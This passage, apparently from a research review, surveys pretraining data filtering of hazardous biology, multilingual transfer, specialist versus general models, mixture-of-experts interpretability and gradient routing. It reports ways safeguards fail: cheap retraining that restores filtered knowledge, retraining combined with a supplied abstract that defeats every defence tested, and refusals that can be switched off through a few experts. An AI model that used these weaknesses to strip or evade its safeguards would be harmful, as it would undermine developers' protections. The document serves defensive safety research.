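Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents had too few matches to need further checks. A small classifier then estimated whether each of the others was hazardous, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. For the main stage of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the first stage flagged, 8.4% of the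 total. This must have discarded a lot of harmless biology, but they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Measuring what the models didn't know was harder. On the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

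The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards, circuit breaking, but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

Even so, 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of the original training data, and a later estimate puts the computing cost of such an attack at under $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable data to be the larger obstacle, because the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

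Filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. They did well on questions when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activity on hazardous text, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) reported more modest results. Filtering lowered a model's score on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing about a third of its advantage over guessing. Its other abilities did not decline significantly at this setting, but stricter filters mainly damaged its ordinary chemistry and biology skills.

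In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) reduced this kind of damage by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. An article about greenhouse farming, for example, may contain only a few words about *E. coli*. Their classifier reads the context on both sides of each word, because a word like "virus" may refer to a pathogen or to malware. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

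The largest token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents instead of tokens was equivalent to cutting the computation by a factor of only about 30. On two sets of medical exam questions, filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The token-filtered models could still recognise medical questions, and they learned to refuse them without refusing ordinary requests. The document-filtered model learned to do this poorly and refused many ordinary requests.

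Developers can also narrow a specialist model further by leaving dangerous data out of its training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Retraining on the missing viral families restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. The relevant sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would not face the data problem that O'Brien and colleagues describe.

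| Study | Subject removed | Largest model (parameters) | Effect on that subject | Effect on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Chance level when the options are hidden | None observed |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons of mass destruction | Not stated | A third of the advantage over guessing lost | None significant at the chosen setting |
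| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Worse predictions, mostly for retroviruses | Almost none |

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in the medical and protein studies, and Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. In the protein models, the effect increases because unfiltered models improve faster on viral proteins as they grow than filtered models do.

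Missing information may not fully explain why filtered models resist retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that the speed of relearning can also depend on the mathematical form of the released weights, even if the model's outputs stay the same. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining made it substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did.

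The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering is more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because detailed scientific facts appear in few documents, while a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without any precise knowledge.

These results support the argument from absent ability, at least where attackers can't retrain the model or supply the missing facts. They give little support to the argument from interference, because a generalist without virology still represents nearly everything else and its remaining features are about as crowded as before.

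### When tasks help each other and when they compete

The drawbacks of a specialist also depend on what it loses by not learning other tasks. Training on one task can improve performance on another (transfer) or reduce it (task interference). Multilingual training provides the best measurements of both effects, because researchers can vary the number of languages while keeping the type of task the same.

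*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer between two languages, it compares a model trained only on the target language with one trained on equal amounts of both. Suppose the Spanish model reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. If Catalan text neither helps nor hurts, the bilingual model will need 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss on Spanish. Catalan has helped if the model needs fewer tokens than that, and interfered if it needs more.

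Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. Across all pairs, though, interference was more common than benefit, and the average score was negative even for pairs that share a script (−0.23, compared with −0.39 for those that don't). The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. *Interference Matrix* (2025), a study of 83 languages in a different type of model, also found that script predicts interference better than language family does. In that study, languages with little training text were both more vulnerable to interference and more likely to cause it, so a language that lacks data won't necessarily benefit from being trained alongside others.

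To find out what happens with many languages, Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula for the loss on each language:

L = L∞ + A·K^0.11/N^α + B·K^(−0.04)/D^β

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text per language, and L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data were. The other letters are positive constants. The second term grows with K because more languages have to share the same parameters. The third term shrinks with K because the model can learn a little about each language from text in the others. Interference therefore dominates when the model is small for the number of languages, and transfer dominates when the model is large but is trained on little text in each language.

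According to the formula, a model that covers four times as many languages equally well needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language. Training it takes about 3.8 times as much computation, almost the same as training four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages, which takes four times as much. Each separate model is about 29% smaller than the combined one, so it takes less computation to run, but a company has to store and maintain four of them.

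The benefits of multilingual training are uneven, and English, the language with the most text, was hurt the most. This is the limitation of Stein's paradox in practice, and it gives a company that only wants an English model a reason to train one separately.

Longpre and colleagues also compared training a single-language model from scratch with fine-tuning a multilingual one. With 2 billion parameters, fine-tuning was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The computation needed to reach this crossover grew roughly as the 1.65th power of model size. If the trend continues, a model ten times as large would need about 4.5 times as much text before training from scratch did better.

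This may explain why pruning did so well on Python. At Michaud and colleagues' batch size, training on 144 billion tokens would take more than two million steps, so their models trained from scratch probably never came near the crossover. Programming has enough public text for a specialist to reach it, but many narrower subjects don't.

In some domains, neither effect is large. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins, the models' loss on other proteins barely changed. In their 650-million-parameter model, removing some viral families had little effect on performance on other viral families. The two largest models improved slightly at predicting which parts of a non-viral protein touch. A developer of protein models can therefore leave out viruses with almost no harm to other work.

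### Specialists and generalists in late 2026

Hurricane forecasting is a clear case where a dedicated model leads. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reported that three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, September 2026) found that DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts so far that season, by up to 30% at five days, and had predicted storm strength about as well.

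This specialist still had broad training within its field. When Google DeepMind introduced its cyclone model in 2025, it said the model had learned from reconstructions of past weather worldwide and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Hurricanes are rare, and the physics that drives them also produces ordinary weather. Atmospheric measurements are very different from the text that language models mostly train on, so a chatbot's general knowledge probably gives it little advantage in forecasting cyclones.

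General models have done much better in mathematics. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of the company's general Gemini model solved five of six, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. By September 2026, OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The best score was about 5% when that tier appeared in July 2025.

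*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialist and a generalist unusually directly. The specialist, which had extra training in programming and hand-designed strategies for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, placed around the middle of the field under contest rules. A later general model, o3, reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without those strategies. General models have since taken on much larger programming jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes supervising Claude as it translated about 535,000 lines of code into the Rust programming language in 11 days.

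By 2023, a general model had outscored a specialist on medical exam questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) used careful prompting to get GPT-4 to score 90.2% on questions styled after the US medical licensing exam. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned for medicine, had scored 86.5%. Exam questions test only a small part of medical work, so this result doesn't show that a generalist is better in a hospital.

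Most of these comparisons set a newer general model against an older specialist, so the results reflect both breadth and a year or so of progress. They don't prove a specialist built with the same effort would lose. But buyers do face this choice, because specialist developers have to keep up with companies that spend far more on general models.

Many of the specialists, including Med-PaLM 2 and OpenAI's competitive programming model, began as general language models. Michaud and colleagues note that developers typically make domain-specific models by fine-tuning general ones. Such a model may be excellent at its task, but it probably keeps much of the generalist's other knowledge, so neither safety argument applies to it strongly.

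Small specialists still do well when the job is simple and the volume is large, as in filtering training data. Chen and colleagues used a small classifier for this because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been too expensive to run on everything. When they tried Claude as a second check on the documents the classifier flagged, the filter no longer reduced hazardous knowledge.

Rathi and Radford also found that a pair of small purpose-built models beat a larger general one at spotting medical words. The pair had 122 million parameters in total and scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the general model had 395 million and scored 0.81. But making half of the small models' training text medical changed the score by less than 0.01, so most of the advantage came from a design that suited the task and from training on educational web text, and hardly any from concentrating on medicine.

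The cost advantage of specialists may also be short-lived. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a specialist that costs a tenth as much to run as an equally good generalist would lose its advantage in about eleven months, unless its developers kept improving it too.

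### Separate circuits or one algorithm?

Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes large models general. A model might be a collection of many separate circuits, each suited to a particular kind of task. If so, developers should in principle be able to extract the programming circuits and get a small model that programs as well as the original. Alternatively, a model might rely mostly on one shared algorithm in every subject. A strong programming model would then need that algorithm too, and would be hard to make much smaller or less general than the original.

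The language experiments are a rough test of this. If every language had its own circuits of equal size, a model with four times as many languages would need about four times as many parameters. The fitted formula from Longpre and colleagues requires only 1.4 times as many. By the same formula, a model with a tenth of the languages would still need about 57% of the parameters, which suggests that languages share most of their circuits. Programming and virology may share less, since different languages often express the same ideas. If they do share a large core, a specialist would have to be nearly as large as a generalist. That would make it expensive, but it would support premise 2, because the specialist could also be nearly as wide while storing fewer concepts.

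Other results suggest that some parts are separate. Siam and colleagues destroyed a model's mathematical or coding skill by deleting a tenth of its neurons, with much less effect on conversation. But those neurons may hold only the subject-specific part of the skill, because the method selects neurons that are more active on the target subject than on other tasks and ignores any that all tasks use equally.

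The filtering experiments show that a model can lack most of the facts of a subject and still be good at others. This is compatible with either answer, because a shared algorithm would still need facts to work on. Perhaps the most plausible view is that general skills such as reading and reasoning are in a shared core, and much of the factual knowledge is outside it. Developers could then leave out dangerous facts with little harm to the model's other abilities, as the filtering studies did, but they could not remove the ability to reason about those facts without making the model worse at its main job.

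The two answers make different predictions about a coding assistant that has never seen any virology. If it has only programming circuits, it should fail to understand a virology paper in its prompt. If it relies on a shared core, it should be able to read the paper and answer questions about it, as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did with scientific abstracts. Those models had learned from broad text that included plenty of other science, so testing the two answers would require giving the same test to a strong model trained on little except code.

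## Does mixture-of-experts routing keep concepts apart?

A developer who wants narrow parts without training a narrow model might look for them inside a generalist. Mixture-of-experts models seem promising because each token passes through only a few of a layer's experts. They are also common. The ten highest-ranked models with published designs on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts, according to *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026).

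Each expert might handle fewer concepts than an ordinary layer does, which would reduce interference between concepts and let developers read or remove the expert as a unit. There is some evidence of reduced interference, but little evidence that developers could remove experts cleanly.

### How the router works

Each layer has its own router, which is a matrix P with one row per expert. For a token whose activity is x, the router computes a list of scores, g = Px, and converts them to probabilities:

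pᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / (exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + … + exp(g_N))

where N is the number of experts. The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the token "virus" reaches a layer that runs two of its four experts for each token, and the router's scores for the four are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer therefore runs the first two experts and adds 0.64E₁(x) + 0.24E₂(x) to the token's activity, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. (Some models rescale the two weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.) The next layer has different experts and routes the token again.

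Real models have more experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of 32 for each token, OLMoE-1B-7B uses 8 of 64, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128.

Without some correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Many developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty to the loss:

penalty = αN(f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + f_Nq_N)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, qᵢ is the average probability the router assigns it, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four experts and one active at a time, perfectly even use gives a penalty of α, and sending everything to one expert gives 4α. Some newer models adjust the router's choices directly instead of adding a penalty, also to keep use even.

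Using experts evenly makes it hard for any of them to specialize in a subject as narrow as virology. In gpt-oss-20b or OLMoE, even use means that each expert processes about one token in eight. If virology makes up one token in 10,000, an expert that handled nothing else would be idle almost all the time, and load balancing would send it tokens from other subjects. A layer that runs 8 experts per token would need about 80,000 experts before an evenly used one could handle only virology.

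### Less superposition in toy models

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to the toy model of superposition, in which a network compresses a list of known features and then reconstructs it. They compared an ordinary dense layer of six dimensions with three two-dimensional experts, with only one expert active at a time. Given 20 features, the dense layer represented 10 and the experts represented 8. Features in different experts did not interfere with each other, whereas any two in the dense layer could.

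The next experiment used 100 features and divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Each dimension held fewer features as the number of experts grew, and the dense layer held the most per dimension. But the dense layer reconstructed the features more accurately at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. The networks with experts stored only about one feature per dimension, while the dense layer stored more, with overlap between them. Part of the reduction in interference therefore came from representing fewer features, which is also how a narrow model would reduce it.

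Experts in the toy model are completely separate because the set-up has each one compress features into its own dimensions. In a language model, the experts all add their outputs to the same activations, where features from different experts can overlap again.

The toy experts also did not specialise reliably. In 100 networks with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly. When Chaudhari and colleagues set up the router so that each expert began with its own group of features, the number fell to 335. An expert usually represented only the most important features in its group cleanly.

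### Cleaner neurons in real models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones. They used sparse probing, which measures how many neurons a probe needs to detect a concept. For each concept, they chose the neurons whose average activity differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, then trained a probe on only 1, 2, 4 or up to 64 of them. The more neurons the probe needs, the more the network has spread the concept out, and a neuron that is enough on its own is probably close to monosemantic.

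Across 58 concepts, probes on experts often did nearly as well with one neuron as with many. Probes on dense layers did much worse than those on experts when limited to one neuron, and adding neurons only partly closed the gap. The difference was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts. Single neurons tracked concepts less cleanly in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

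The most useful comparison is between OLMoE-1B-7B and the dense OLMo-7B, from the same model family. Both have about 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion for each token. OLMoE still had the cleaner neurons, so its advantage over dense models can't come simply from having more total parameters.

### How far the test favours experts

Two choices in the design helped the experts, and together they might explain much of the result.

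The first is that the probes were given only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert. This is partly fair, since a neuron can't respond to a token its expert never receives. But Herbst and colleagues balanced the examples with and without a concept before this filtering, which can undo the balance. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases found.) The filtering also hides failures that matter for safety, since a malware probe on one expert could score perfectly and still miss every malware token that the router sends elsewhere.

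The second is that they reported the best layer for each dense model but the best expert in any layer for each mixture-of-experts model. They could choose from 32 layers in OLMo-7B, 1,024 experts in OLMoE, and 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each expert also receives fewer test tokens, so its score is more affected by chance.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose every probe has a true accuracy of 80%, tokens divide evenly among the experts, and the researchers choose the winner using the same test scores they report.

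| Model | Candidates | Test tokens for each | Expected score of the luckiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 32 layers | 1,250 | 82% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 experts | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 experts | 78 | 95% |

*Assumes 5,000 tokens per concept, a quarter of them for testing, and independent errors.*

Chance alone would make experts look better than dense layers, and sparser routing look better still. The true effect is unlikely to be zero, especially since the toy models show an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain. A fairer test would divide each dense layer into groups of neurons the size of an expert, give each group a similar share of tokens, and choose the best performer on separate text.

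The result is also limited evidence about safety because of the concepts tested. They were parts of speech, elements of program code and of the typesetting language LaTeX, and surface properties such as whether a token contains a digit. None was a subject like virology or malware. Single-purpose neurons also may not require experts, since Cammarata found mostly such neurons in Qwen3-32B, a dense model.

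### Can one label describe an expert?

Herbst and colleagues went on to label whole experts. For each expert, they gave a language model 20 passages in which that expert had most changed the network's activity, and asked for a one-sentence description. A second model used the description to try to distinguish 10 passages that activated the expert from 10 that activated others. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8. The experts appeared to perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, continuing patent documents, or completing the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

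These scores are less impressive than they look, because always answering yes would score 0.67 on this test. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) repeated the labelling method with a harder test, in which 15 passages activated the expert and 85 did not. The labels scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, compared with 0.26 for always answering yes.

In one failure that Herbst and colleagues describe, an OLMoE expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations, and 11 of its 20 passages contained "i.e.". The expert also completed "jungle", "Answers", web addresses and file paths. Because the label covered only the expert's most frequent task, the passages picked out using it were all relevant but made up only 30% of the relevant passages.

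Herbst and colleagues wrote new prompts to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. The matching expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. They also report that the router did not select the expert at all for 80% of prompts written for other experts. But OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so even if the router used all experts equally, each would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens. The results therefore show that the experts do what their labels describe, but not that they do little else.

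### Why unrelated topics share an expert

Lasy and colleagues distinguish two accounts of specialisation. Each expert handles one coherent subject, such as medicine, in the domain account, and a collection of small, unrelated topics in the superposed account. Language contains many more topics than a layer has experts, so topics have to share experts, and the accounts differ on whether the topics that share an expert are similar.

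To find out, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity into features and estimated how much each feature influenced the router's choice of each expert. They took the 20 most influential features for each expert, described them in words, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert handled one domain, its 20 features should fall into a single group. If features were assigned at random to groups of equal size, an expert's 20 features would fall into about 16.6 groups on average. The actual average was 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b.

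Experts are therefore more coherent than chance, but only by about a third of the distance from chance to a single domain. Even this estimate may be too high, because real groups differ in size, and a random assignment occupies fewer groups when their sizes are unequal. Expecting exactly one group is strict, though, since a real medical expert might have features in separate groups for drugs and anatomy. But some descriptions combine topics that no reasonable grouping would put together. One expert responded to instructions for the C preprocessor and to herbs and spices, and another to medical conditions and electronic components.

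The researchers also ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal documents and code, through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts strongly preferred one source, but most received a mix of sources close to that of the whole collection. This makes it unlikely that experts specialise in broad subjects, though they could still specialise in something that cuts across the sources, such as grammar.

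Interference may explain why this happens. In the toy models, features that are seldom active together can share space with little interference. Suppose virology, genetics and web design each come up in 1% of tokens. If virology and web design are independent, they coincide in one token in 10,000. If half of all virology tokens also involve genetics, those two coincide in one token in 200, which is 50 times as often. An expert that combines virology with web design will therefore have much less interference than one that combines virology with genetics.

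If this is right, the routing that best avoids interference produces experts that mix unrelated subjects, and removing an expert to get rid of one subject also removes the others. The argument is plausible but indirect, because Lasy and colleagues did not train models under different levels of pressure from interference to see whether the mixing changed.

Load balancing can also keep experts from specializing by subject. A document is usually about one subject, so a small batch of training text covers only a few. If training penalizes uneven use of the experts within each batch, the router has to spread a batch that is mostly programming across all of them. Over many batches, every expert then learns some programming and some of everything else. This mixing should matter less when developers balance over large batches. OLMoE's training batches held 4 million tokens, but OpenAI has not published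 the batch size for gpt-oss-20b.

### Experts that every subject uses

Some experts seem to be active whatever the subject. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the questions of a general-knowledge test into nine areas, such as mathematics, biomedicine and law, and recorded the router's weights in three models. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the areas. They called each layer's group of such experts a standing committee.

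The committees had one to five experts each. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the weight, even though the model also has two always-active experts that should already handle general work. OLMoE's committees received between about 15% and 44% of the weight. Committee members tended to process words such as "the", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms went to many different experts depending on the context.

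The committees may result partly from the method. By default, the researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in similar ways. This would also explain how a few experts could receive most of the routing weight in a model trained to use its experts evenly. Load balancing applies to all tokens together, so one kind of token can always go to the same experts as long as other tokens go elsewhere.

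The same analysis, repeated on web text in ten languages and grouped by language instead of subject, again found small committees of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with between 12% and 66% of the weight. But the members were often different. In 6 of the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the two committees had no expert in common. So a few experts may dominate for any given kind of text without being a fixed core that the model uses for everything.

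Committee members are important for the text on which the researchers found them. Suppressing one layer's committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and raised the share of questions with no answer from 3% to between 36% and 38%. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. Suppression also gives the remaining experts much larger weights than normal, which might cause damage by itself.

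An expert with a large effect on virology questions may have an equally large effect on law questions, so developers would have to test it on other subjects before treating it as a virology expert.

### Routing follows the geometry of activity

Routing depends on meaning as well as spelling. In the model studied in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts that processed the word "bank" differed between a passage about rivers and one about finance. The few experts used in both contexts mostly handled function words.

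Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain this with the mathematics of the router. Because the router only multiplies the activity by a matrix, two tokens with activity x and x′ receive scores that differ by at most

‖Px − Px′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖x − x′‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that P can stretch any vector. If the activity is similar, the scores must be similar too, and the tokens will usually go to the same experts. The paper proves a tighter version of this limit and confirms the pattern in five models. The reverse doesn't hold, since tokens with very different activity sometimes go to the same experts.

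On this account, the router can only separate concepts that are already distinct in the shared activity. Malware and penetration testing produce similar activity, so a monitor has difficulty distinguishing them and the router will tend to send them to the same experts. Routing is therefore least likely to help with the related concepts that cause the most trouble in a narrow coding assistant.

The geometry also clarifies the effect of load balancing. Each token's activity can be written as μ + ξ, where μ is a direction that all tokens share and ξ is what distinguishes each token. If μ raised one expert's score, the router would favour that expert for every token. To keep use even, the router learns to give μ the same effect on every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a small batch of programming text, μ may include the topic itself, so the router would learn to ignore the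 topic. This may explain why, in a 2025 experiment by Qiu and others, models lost their specialisation by topic when the developers balanced use over small batches. The paper found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing penalty, but not in models trained without one.

Texts that a model represents similarly are often not ones a person would consider similar. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by different language models, and recorded which experts processed them in three mixture-of-experts models. Two solutions shared about 60% of their most-used experts, whether they were different models' solutions to the same problem or one model's solutions to different problems. The way a model writes seems to influence routing about as much as the problem it is solving.

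Routing can also change when a model moves from processing a prompt to generating an answer. In late layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them, and the routing diverged only as the model generated its answer to the question. When the researchers kept just 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, but its loss on generated answers rose substantially. A team that tested removing experts only on prompts could wrongly conclude that those experts did nothing.

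### How clean neurons fit inside mixed experts

The evidence for monosemantic neurons is compatible with the evidence for polysemantic experts, because an expert can cover many subjects even if each of its neurons responds to only one. An expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, so one can respond only to C preprocessor instructions and another only to herbs. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that mixing subjects may help neurons stay monosemantic, because topics that rarely occur together seldom compete for an expert's neurons on the same token.

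The shared activity can be mixed even if both the neurons and the routing are clean. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) showed this with a design in which each expert can write to only one dimension of the shared activity, so two experts in the same layer can't overwrite each other. They trained this design alongside a standard mixture of experts and a dense model on 10 billion tokens of science and code.

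A language model measured readability by describing what activated each dimension of a layer's output and rating how well each description fitted new passages. The score is 0 if a description fits no better than one written for another dimension, and 1 if it fits perfectly.

| Design | Parameters | Loss (lower is better) | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 104 million | 2.45 | 0.375 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 364 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
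| Experts with separate outputs | 274 million | 2.42 | 0.523 |

The standard mixture predicted text best but had the least readable outputs, so routing alone doesn't necessarily make a layer's output easier to read. Its low readability score doesn't prove that its features overlap more, since they could be cleanly separated along directions other than the individual dimensions.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers generated data from 32 hidden causes and trained both kinds of mixture to make predictions from it. The choice of experts revealed the hidden cause about equally well in both designs, so both routers had learned to separate the causes. But the standard experts mixed the causes together again when they wrote to the same dimensions. Experts with separate outputs kept the causes further apart, with almost no loss of accuracy on this simple task.

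In the language models, however, separating the outputs removed most of the standard mixture's advantage in loss. The separation also holds only within one layer's output, and later layers can recombine what was separated. The design therefore trades some capability for readability, much as sparse weights do, though it seems to sacrifice far less.

### What developers can monitor and remove

A monitor needs a signal more specific than the router's choice of expert, such as the activity of a neuron inside the expert. In gpt-oss-20b, each expert processes about one token in eight, so an alarm triggered by the selection of a particular expert would go off in almost every request of 100 tokens.

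A single expert combines unrelated topics, but the path a token takes through several layers may keep concepts apart. Ye and colleagues recorded the highest-scoring expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that had followed the same path. Tokens in the same group usually had something in common. One group contained words for exhibitions in English and Chinese, and another contained words for sugar, cholesterol and fat in three languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python.

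Ye and colleagues explain this by dividing the activity into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that the router's matrix cancels out. The part that affects the scores changes greatly between layers, so each layer sorts tokens differently. As a result, the sequence of choices across layers is much more specific than any single choice.

Paths may not be better for monitoring than the activity itself, though. When Ye and colleagues grouped tokens directly by their activity, at least 95% of the groups were also interpretable, but these groups mostly contained repetitions of one token. Groups based on the routing part brought together different words with a similar function. That could help a monitor recognise a malware request in unfamiliar wording, but Ye and colleagues did not test any monitor. A monitor would also need to recognise dangerous paths it had never encountered,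 because there are about 35 trillion possible paths through nine layers of 32 experts.

Removing a whole path isn't useful, because every expert on it also belongs to many other paths. Removing individual neurons might be more precise, but the rest of the network may still represent the same knowledge. Gu and colleagues found that edits don't stay within one expert.

Lasy and colleagues discuss several studies that seem to show experts working as separable parts. One team removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, others found experts that are used more for certain languages, and another switched safety refusals on and off through a small set of experts. These results show that some experts contribute to an ability, but they don't rule out that those experts also do other things, or that other experts have the ability too. The second possibility matters more for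 a coding assistant meant to lack virology, because the experts kept for coding may also contain knowledge about viruses.

If refusals can be switched off through a few experts, anyone who downloads the model can do it without retraining. Routing has then made a safety behaviour easy to remove, while the dangerous knowledge may be spread over many experts. To be able to remove the knowledge instead, developers would have to control where the network stores it during training.

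## Modules trained so that they can be removed

Developers can influence where a network stores an ability by restricting which weights each piece of training data can change. If nearly all the learning from virology papers happens in one part of the network, deleting that part should remove most of that knowledge.

### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can adjust all the weights, each according to its gradient (how much a small change to that weight would change the error). Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplied the gradients by a mask that depends on the data. In the simplest form, a training example z changes a weight w by

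−η × m(z) × (gradient of the error on z with respect to w)

where η is the learning rate and the mask m(z) is 1 if the example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The whole network still takes part in the prediction, and the mask restricts only what it learns.

They first tried this on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Images of 0 to 4 could train only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the other 16. A decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. They also had to penalise large values in the compressed code to encourage the halves to specialise. A network trained on only one group of digits can redraw the other quite well, so keeping data away from part of a network doesn't guarantee that the part can't handle that data.

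In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let the word "California" train only one dimension of the activity in the middle layers. Afterwards, that dimension also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not restricted those words in this way. They call this effect absorption, and it is useful because developers can rarely label every relevant document.

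The hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, for example, caught 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces selective gradient masking, a variant that treats uncertain documents separately. It reserves some neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) for the subject that developers may want to remove.

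| Training text | Reserved part during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the sensitive subject | On | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Off | Everything else |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The second rule teaches the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, which the developers set to zero after training.

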